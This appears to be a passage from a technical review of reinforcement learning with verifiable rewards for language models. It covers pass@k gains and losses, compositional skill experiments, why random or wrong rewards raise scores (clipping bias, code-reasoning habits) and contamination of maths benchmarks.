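Many of the gains are weak evidence of a new ability. A problem that the base model solves once in 200 attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256, so the base model could probably already solve some of the 265. If a problem's true success rate has not changed, a single success across the two samples is equally likely to fall in either one, but five successes have only a 3% chance of all falling in the later sample. At epoch 20, only 3 of the 38 gains rested on five or more correct answers, whereas the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.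 The evidence that the model lost abilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gained them.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, from which standard GRPO learns nothing. They gave each wrong answer a negative reward that did not cancel out within the group, so the update made the wrong answers less probable and left more probability for everything else. On the harder benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

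Suqin Yuan and colleagues designed a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. The clearest gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three problems out of 30. These results come from one model, with a single run of each method. They support the researchers' explanation of the losses, but they don't show whether the model learned entirely new solutions. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails in all eight rollouts 66% of the time, even though it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts.

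### Why rare correct answers disappear

The losses are puzzling at first because the ideal solution with a drift penalty raises the probability of every correct answer relative to the wrong ones. Pass@k should then rise at every k on any problem the model could already sometimes solve.

Real training samples only a few answers to each problem, so it can miss correct answers that the base model rarely gives. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the losses concentrate on problems the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. But 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so GRPO gets no signal from them. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the correct answer even rarer before training samples and rewards it.

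This explanation fits Yue and colleagues' runs, where training first made the model more accurate and then narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Zhou's measurements are less useful than the argument because they include 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 overall. These counts cannot both be right if they describe the same set.

By this argument, training may eliminate a sound method even when only that method earns a reward. Suppose the method solves a hard problem but appears in 1% of rollouts, while a shortcut produces a wrong answer in the other 99%. Rewards should make the sound method more common, but it may disappear before it has earned enough of them.

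### Do agents that use tools behave differently?

When a model can search for information, extra attempts may not make up for a poor strategy. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to first look up the director's name and then search for that person. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and training it with GRPO on 200 questions. Half were "bridge" questions like the one about the director, and half were comparison questions that needed two separate searches.

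On 100 new bridge questions, the base model did slightly better than the trained model at k = 1, with 36.3% against 33.5%. The trained model caught up near k = 4 and led by 81% to 77% at k = 64, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. SFT on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions lowered the k = 64 score to 73%, so exposure to the questions was not enough to produce the gain.

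The trained model leads by four questions because it gained five and lost one. If training had no effect and each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The model also gained five and lost one on the comparison questions. For the combined ten gains and two losses, the chance falls to about 4%, but the matching result on the comparison questions weakens Zhai and colleagues' claim that the expansion is specific to questions that need a chain of searches. On 100 mathematics problems outside its training, the model gained three and lost three.

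Zhai and colleagues describe the "expansion" as a reweighting of strategies that the base model already had. Both the base model and the trained model gained little from searching beyond two rounds. The base model predicted the trained model's searches fairly well and the trained model's reasoning about the results less well. The trained model's searches also stayed varied, with an average of 46 different sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 15 after SFT. RLVR therefore does not always narrow a model's behaviour, and a model that stays varied may still benefit from extra attempts.

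### Building new skills from old ones

Public benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a skill is new to a model, because nobody knows everything the model saw in pretraining. Several researchers have therefore invented tasks in which they control what the model learns before RLVR begins.

Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text, but not combinations, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on some combinations, and it learned to apply functions in pairings it had not been trained on and in longer chains. Further training by imitation did not have this effect. They argue that RLVR can produce a new skill if the model already has the component skills.

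Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested that condition with biographies of invented people. Some questions required Qwen2.5-1.5B to recall facts from training, others required it to read facts in the prompt, and combined questions required both. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to recall who that editor's business partner was and what the partner did for a living.

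After SFT on the two separate skills, the model answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar they were. RLVR then nearly doubled its accuracy, and the gain persisted at k = 512. When Cheng and colleagues first taught the model only one of the two skills, RLVR improved its accuracy on unfamiliar questions much less.

A model trained with SFT directly on the combined questions reached 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relationships but only 18% on chains containing a relationship that had not appeared in the training questions. It had memorised particular chains, which is a shortcut in the sense used here. Further RLVR barely improved its accuracy, and by k = 32 the model did as well without RLVR as with it. One likely reason RLVR did not remove the shortcut is that the memorised chains already earned the reward on most training questions, so there was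 little pressure to replace or strengthen them.

The experiment shows that a model's starting point affects whether RLVR extends what it can solve. Before RLVR, the model with both separate skills could answer about a quarter of even the least familiar questions, so the experiment doesn't show that RLVR created the combined skill from nothing.

### New patterns in number puzzles

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a more specific kind of novelty using the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 10, 5 and 7 make 9 as 10/5 + 7, which has the pattern A/B + C. Park and colleagues classified solutions by pattern. They removed every puzzle built on A/B + C from the training data, including its four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest.

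The trained model still learned to solve the missing puzzles. The base model could write expressions with these patterns but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RLVR mainly added the ability to recognise when a pattern would work. Whether that is a new skill or a very large improvement in an old one depends partly on definitions, but the model could not have acquired it by memorising solutions with that pattern during RLVR.

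Park and colleagues also trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers and tested them on larger ones. With 32 attempts per puzzle, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. They had most trouble with patterns such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to commit to a division before working out the complicated divisor. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model used four-number patterns, it was right 61% of the time if it divided one number by an expression of the other three, and 88% of the time if it divided one pair by the other. RLVR therefore extended what the models could solve more easily to some combinations of familiar steps than to others.

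### When the parts are not enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asked whether two measurements of a base model could predict what RLVR would do for it: how often the model already produces a complete correct solution, and whether it can carry out each step separately when told which step to take. If the model can do both, RLVR should mainly make its correct solutions more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but rarely combines them, RLVR might extend the range of problems it can solve. If it cannot carry out the steps, it probably needs other training first.

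The test used strings of five digits and two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134. The other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after 9, and so turns 82134 into 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. Qu gave three small models different amounts of SFT and then the same RLVR. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems:

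| SFT before RLVR | Pass@1, before → after RLVR | Pass@64, before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. The same happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, also started with no successes on the test problems, yet it reached 48% after RLVR. Before RLVR, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were enough for it to start learning.

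The last two rows show how the same training can look like expansion or sharpening. With 100 combined examples, both pass@1 and pass@64 rose substantially. With 300, pass@64 was already high, so most of the improvement was in pass@1. Studies that start from models with different abilities can therefore reach opposite conclusions even when their results are consistent.

The rate at which a model already produced complete solutions predicted these results fairly well, but Qu acknowledges that testing the steps separately has not yet been shown to improve the prediction. Some models that had been trained on the second operation only within combined examples later used it correctly in full solutions but failed almost every test of it alone.

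### Extending reach with a teacher

If RLVR fails on problems where no rollout succeeds, one remedy is to supply a few successful solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, they first sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model could solve. They then ran SFT on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems. The model typically needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve ten of these, and the other ten were just too hard for it to solve within 256 attempts. Finally, they applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

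The new method raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points over the base models, across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models failed to solve 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

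This expansion is larger than those that studies of ordinary RLVR found on public mathematics benchmarks, but RLVR alone did not produce it. The teacher's solutions could have introduced methods that the models lacked, as in distillation. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. For example, a model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 at k = 1, far below what such a model would normally achieve. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from the models adapting to an unsuitable test set-up. Even so, the approach of Cai and colleagues fits Qu's result, since a few examples of a complete solution can give RLVR something to reinforce.

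### Why reach does not reveal the method

Pass@k measures only whether a model reached the right answer, so a sound solution, a remembered answer and a lucky guess all count the same. A change in pass@k therefore cannot show by itself whether training removed or amplified a shortcut.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random scores 25% at k = 1 but 99% at k = 16. A second model consistently solves 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answers to the others, so it scores 60% at every k. If training turned the first model into the second, pass@16 would fall by 39 points even though the model had replaced guessing with a sound method. A model that always chose A would also score the same at every k, at about 25% if the options were shuffled. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests, which avoids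 the most extreme version of this problem.

Memorization can also make the results misleading. Suppose a base model recalls the answer to a published problem once in 100 attempts, and training makes it recall the answer every time. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 100%, while pass@256 rises only from 92% to 100%. The curves would look the same if the base model had instead used a sound method once in 100 attempts and training had made it use that method every time.

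CoT-Pass@K filters out many guesses, but it would not catch a model that had memorised a whole solution. Qu suggests looking for problems that a model solves even though it fails at the steps they seem to require. Such a mismatch could indicate a shortcut or contamination. Qu's own experiment shows that it could also be a false alarm, if the model can use a step in context but not when tested on it separately. Measuring pass@k on reworded problems would more directly test whether the model's ability to solve them depends on familiar wording.

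Yue and colleagues relied mostly on published problems, so the base models may have solved an unknown share of them by recall. Recall is much less likely with Cheng and colleagues' invented people, Park and colleagues' generated puzzles and Qu's digit strings. These three studies also provide the clearest evidence that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot, although their models were small and their tasks simple.

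The effect of RLVR on shortcuts depends mostly on how the base model gets its correct answers. RLVR may make a sound method more common if that method already produces some of them. But if the base model recalls all of its correct answers from memory, its high pass@k means only that training has many recalled answers to reinforce.

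## Why do random or wrong rewards raise scores in some models?

To test how much of a gain comes from a model's existing habits, researchers can train it with rewards that carry no useful information about the correct answers. If scores still rise, the model cannot have learned the improvement from the answer key. Shao and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, and some of the useless rewards raised its score almost as much as correct ones did.

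### The rewards and the gains

Every run trained the model with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Only the reward differed. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
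|---|---|---|
| Correct | An answer that matched the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | An answer that matched the most common of 64 the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something in a LaTeX box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so Shao and colleagues treat differences of less than about 2 points as possible noise. They suspect the newer problems are less similar to what the model learned in pretraining. The rival explanation is that the model recalls published test problems.

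They repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen2.5-Math and eight other open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly when rewarded for formatting, majority-vote answers or incorrect answers. The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards.

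The starting score of 49.4% may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the paper by Shao and colleagues in a critique of baseline scores in RLVR research, and a research note on the paper by the chip company Graphcore cites 64.3% as the better figure. From that baseline, the gain would shrink from 21.4 to 6.5 points for random rewards and from 29.1 to 14.2 points for correct ones. Random rewards would then produce less than half the gain of correct rewards, instead of nearly three quarters. This correction is rough because it compares scores from different test set-ups, but it suggests that much of the training's effect was to recover performance the model could already show under better conditions.

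Unlike random rewards, incorrect rewards still carry information about the response, which makes their effect easier to explain. To earn one, the model has to finish its response and state a wrong answer that the verifier can read and that the model is fairly likely to give. Shao and colleagues point out that such answers often follow largely reasonable working, and that a few are variants of the correct answer that the extractor failed to recognise. The unrewarded rollouts include some correct answers, but also garbled and unfinished ones.

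### A habit of reasoning in code

Much of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from its tendency to reason in code, writing a program and then predicting its output. Before training, its MATH-500 answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they used code and 28.0% when they didn't. Rewarding format or incorrect answers raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards took longer but eventually raised it to 95.6%.

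In Shao and colleagues' random-reward run, the model improved mostly by using code more often, not by reasoning better in code. By their counts, it solved 325 of the 500 problems at step 150, 78 more than at the start. On the 142 problems where it had switched from words to code, its accuracy rose from 24% to 69%, which accounts for 64 of the 78. On the 268 problems it answered in code both times, its accuracy fell slightly, from 61% to 58%.

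The switch to code and the higher accuracy might have had a common cause, so Shao and colleagues also changed the model's use of code directly. They made Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward only for using the word "python", more than 99% of its answers contained code after 20 steps, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the opening sentence.

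Rewarding only answers that avoided "python" blocked the habit. The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so other habits must contribute. One candidate is avoiding repetition, because Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves and a reward for not doing so also raised their scores.

Correct rewards increased the model's use of code at first, but by step 150 it used code on only 47% of the problems, fewer than before training. Its accuracy had reached 78.2%, and it had become better at solving problems in words. Random rewards strengthened the model's habit of using code, and at step 150 it used code on 82% of the problems and scored 65.0%. A reward that tracks correctness can thus move a model away from its dominant habit when another method works better.

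Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed, as it should if reasoning in code is a sound method. But in the examples Shao and colleagues show, the model stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. The method may be sound, but whether the model uses it may depend on familiar wording.

### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

Gupta and Joshi describe a simple formula for the effect of marking errors. If a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, the errors multiply the average learning signal by

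$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that flips a fair coin accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so J = 0 and the average signal is zero.

When the reward is a coin toss, code does not become more likely just because most of the model's answers already contain it. If 10 of 16 rollouts contain code, then on average 5 of them are rewarded and 5 are not. GRPO raises the probability of the rewarded rollouts and lowers that of the others, so the two effects cancel. In general, when the reward is independent of the answer, every rollout has an expected advantage of zero, whatever it contains.

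Changing the probability of a random reward made little difference. Shao and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and in each case the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in a batch contains any rewarded answer. With a probability of zero, the model did not change.

### The clipping argument

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is a bias in clipping. Their set-up uses each batch of rollouts for eight updates. Clipping does nothing at the first update because no probability has changed yet. In later updates, it blocks upward pushes on a token's probability if the ratio ρ of new to old probability is already above 1 + ε, and downward pushes if ρ is already below 1 − ε.

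Between the two limits, upward and downward pushes are both active, and under random rewards they cancel on average. Beyond a limit, only one of them remains. Let μ be the average of the positive part of the advantage, counting negative advantages as zero. The negative part has the same average size, because the advantages average to zero. For a fair coin and groups of 16, μ is about 0.48. The average gradient for a token is then

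$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L] = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon < \rho < 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Clipping therefore pulls back a token whose probability has moved too far in either direction. It affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because the limits are proportional to the old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this token can rise all the way to 1 without being pulled back. A token that started at 0.02 is pulled back once it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that likely tokens keep their chance gains while unlikely tokens lose theirs, so probability gradually shifts toward the tokens that were already likely.

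This would explain the differences between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B favours writing code, which happens to work well. The Llama models that Shao and colleagues checked do not write code, so they have no such habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those are correct, compared with 40% of its answers in words, so strengthening its habit would not help.

The asymmetry is weaker than the example suggests, though, because the probabilities of all possible tokens must sum to 1. If the likely token rises from 0.85 to 0.90, its alternatives together fall from 0.15 to 0.10. That is below their lower limit of 0.12, so clipping pulls them back up and the likely token down. With only two possible tokens, clipping pulls the likely one down when it is above 0.88 and up, equally strongly, when it is below 0.82. The upward pull becomes the stronger of the two only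 below 0.68, so by this calculation the bias towards likely tokens exists but starts only after a large fall.

### Removing the clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by preventing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the objective, increasing the number of rollouts used for each update, and sampling fewer rollouts at a time. The last two changes left one update per batch, so no ratio could change before the update. Random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable improvement on average without it. In the runs with clipping, the model's average token probability and its use of code also increased.

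The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of clipping. The runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change in any direction. The runs with clipping removed varied greatly with the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run), and some reached high accuracy, so clipping cannot be necessary for every gain.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect to the algorithm. In their experiments with random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but rose or fell considerably under PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping. They saw a similar bias without a language model, in a simple bandit problem where a program repeatedly chooses among options with different payoffs. GRPO favoured the options the program was likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, a more basic algorithm, did not.

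In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they attributed the gains from random rewards to the clipping bias and added that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Is the bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping does not explain why random rewards raise scores. (This is not the Chen group that studied reasoning patterns.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards using Shao and colleagues' settings and found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and never more than 0.2%. They also calculated that the training signal without clipping was at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it.

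That ratio doesn't rule out a meaningful drift from clipping, because it ignores direction. The larger signal is random and mostly cancels out, so its accumulated effect grows with the square root of the number of updates. A correction one seventeenth the size that always pointed the same way would accumulate in proportion to the number of updates, so its effect would match the larger signal's after 17², or 289, updates. The runs lasted at least that long. Clipping corrections don't all point the same way, so their real effect must be smaller than in this calculation.

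Their experiments are stronger evidence. In repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Shao and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Both groups saw large differences between seeds, which may be why they disagree about clipping's average effect.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping does affect the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over its possible outputs. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This fits Shao and colleagues' observation that clipping makes the model's tokens more probable on average. The two groups agree that clipping concentrates the model's output but disagree about whether this raises the score.

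Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in some where it rose. When entropy falls, a model concentrates on its most likely answers, which helps if those answers are correct but has no benefit or lowers accuracy if they are wrong. When Chen and colleagues replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME exams, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving over 20 passes through the data. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, made early gains on the same problems.

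They see clipping mainly as a safeguard. Without clipping, random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became enormous and the model's performance collapsed.

### Do stronger models lose less?

To explain which models benefit, Chen and colleagues propose a reward-misalignment model. Suppose that n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. With accurate marking, each correct rollout earns 1 and the group's average reward is n/G, so the correct rollouts together exceed the average by

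$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)$$

Chen and colleagues use this as the ideal signal in favour of correct answers. Coin tosses damage it by rewarding some wrong answers and failing to reward some correct ones. The damage D, the difference between the ideal signal and the one the correct answers actually receive, has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(D)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

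Once a model gets more than half of its answers right, further improvement reduces the average damage and makes it less variable. In a group of 16 answers, for example, the average damage falls from 4 with 8 correct answers to 1.75 with 14, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.66. Rewarded wrong answers also account for a smaller share of the damage. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards and are more likely to improve.

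The formula explains the smoothness better than it explains the improvement. The average damage equals the entire ideal signal, so on average the remaining signal doesn't favour correct answers, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so the average damage is the same for a group with 2 correct answers as for one with 14. A strong model may be less likely to get worse, but its gains must come from something else.

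The model did lead to a useful test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that is much stronger than the Llama models that failed to improve for Shao and colleagues. With clipping, random rewards improved it about as much as they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. The benefit is therefore not limited to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also take this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains, but they weaken that argument by describing the Llama model's base and its teacher as contaminated.

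### The same answers and the same coin tosses

If the quality of the rollouts decided the outcome, two models trained on the same rollouts with the same rewards should respond alike. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later phase that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to generated arithmetic word problems, and both checkpoints then trained separately on each set for 500 updates. The researchers ran every combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with the same random rewards for both checkpoints.

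| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Score before | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so the gain must depend on the model being trained as well as on the answers. One likely factor is familiarity with these word problems, since OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar material.

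Training the checkpoint in the second row on random rewards usually did almost nothing, but one run gained 66.5 points and reached 80%. All 16 runs together gained only about 72 points, so the other 15 gained an average of less than half a point each.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. They started with a checkpoint from later in mid-training, which scored 20.5%. In 32 runs, they kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and the best run finished at 68.5% on real questions. In another 32 runs, they randomized the whole prompt, and no run scored above 23% at any point. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

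Neither case included a problem to solve, so the accuracy of the training answers cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction led the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning, which chance rewards then sometimes reinforced. They acknowledge that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

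### Three stages of response

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve from its current state with a given kind of training and a given budget. For random rewards, they measure it as

$$\Delta_{rand} = \mathbb{E}[\text{score after training}] - \text{score before training}$$

where the average is over the chance events in training. They prove that replacing the answer key with a different one would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged, because nothing in the training depends on it. Any gain must come from the model, the prompts and luck.

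They applied this measure to checkpoints from across OLMo-2's training and described three stages. A "dormant" model hardly responds to any reward. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the average gain was 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. A "receptive" model responds to correct rewards only. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%, and correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. An "autodidactic" model can improve with either. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

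The last stage is less distinct than its name suggests, because further mid-training did not make the response to random rewards dependable. Four of the eight random-reward runs at that checkpoint finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, which means that the other four averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting score of 13.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

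Choosing the best run by its score also uses the correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs this way conveys at most three bits of information about those answers, but that is enough to pick a very good run over seven poor ones. Random-reward training can sometimes reach the best score, but the average across runs is the score to expect.

### How chance can change the average

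Random pushes can change a model's average behaviour even though the pushes themselves average to zero. Mao and colleagues express this with a standard approximation. If f is some smooth measure of behaviour, θ the model's parameters, ĝ the random gradient and η the learning rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\; C\big)$$

Here C measures how much the random gradient varies in each direction, ∇²f describes how f curves, and tr (the trace) combines the two into one number. That number depends on the model and the prompts and can be positive or negative.

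For example, suppose a model uses a good method 10% of the time, and chance is equally likely to raise or lower the natural logarithm of the method's odds by 2. The model then uses the method either 45% or 1.5% of the time, for an average of 23%. If it starts at 65%, the same changes lead to 93% or 20%, and the average falls to 57%. Chance alone can therefore produce a few large gains for a rare method, much like those in OLMo-2. It is a poorer explanation for the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues report for a habit that was already at 65%.

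Clipping played almost no part in the OLMo-2 results. In 27,500 steps of an earlier set of 55 runs, no token's probability moved beyond the clipping limits, yet some of those runs improved. However, the random-reward runs included a small extra penalty term that the correct-reward runs lacked, so their average update may not have been exactly zero.

### Where the explanations fall short

The clipping bias fits both the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math and the weaker Llama and OLMo models and the rise in token probabilities. It cannot explain the gains that all three groups observed without clipping. It may have made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains more consistent without being their only cause.

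Reward misalignment explains why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they would improve, or why two checkpoints responded differently to the same answers and rewards. Reachability measures that difference, with one checkpoint gaining 26.8 points and the other losing 11.8, but it doesn't identify the mechanism or predict which checkpoint would gain.

None of the three explanations alone shows why Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained so much less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Memorised test problems would explain that difference, but not OLMo-2's gains on newly generated arithmetic. More than one process is probably at work, and the mixture may differ between models. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them with 7 or 8 billion.

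Random rewards are still useful as a control. Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers test new training methods on several model families and compare them with spurious rewards. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points and a random reward raises it by 21, the gain is not evidence that the model learned anything from the new reward.

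## How much of the gain is recall of memorised test problems?

Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more on AIME 2024 than on the newer AIME 2025. Contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data, would explain the difference. Training could have raised the score by making the model recall old problems more reliably, without improving its mathematics. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the main reason spurious rewards appear to work on Qwen models.

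### Completing a problem from its opening

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem's text and letting it continue. They counted how often it reproduced the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. In their example about perfect nth powers, the first 40% of the problem doesn't include the number 2²⁴, so the model could not have worked out the answer from that text.

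The table shows how often three base models exactly reproduced the rest of a problem when given its first 60%. AMC is another American competition. This version of LiveMathBench dates from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
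| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model can predict some endings without having memorised them, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of leaked test questions in newer models, warns that completion tests leave room for this explanation. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams provide a check because their problems are similar in style. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama3.1-8B restored the rest for 4 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 3 of the 30 from 2025, so the endings were about equally predictable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 17 from 2024 and 5 from 2025. It also answered 4 of the AIME 2024 problems correctly whether it saw the whole text or only the first 40%.

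On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of problems correctly when given the full text and 53.6% when given only the first 60% of each problem. Wu and colleagues compare the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B, but that model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same set-up, so its low score is weak evidence about memory. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. Its score fell by about two thirds, from 43.6% on complete problems to 15.0% on the shortened ones, while Qwen's fell by about a quarter.

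The audit is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included many MATH-500 problems. It doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers depend on memorisation, because a model may also be able to solve a memorised problem without recalling it.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the apparent gain arises because testing the base model with a chat template lowers its starting score. A chat template is a set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and the Qwen2.5 base models learned to continue plain text without one. Wu and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with it and 67.6% without it.

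When they repeated the experiment of Shao and colleagues, much of the gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. That score was 72.2%, an even higher baseline than the 64.3% that Graphcore cites. Measured against 72.2%, the gain from random rewards in the original experiment disappears and the gain from correct rewards shrinks to about 6 points, although this comparison is just as rough.

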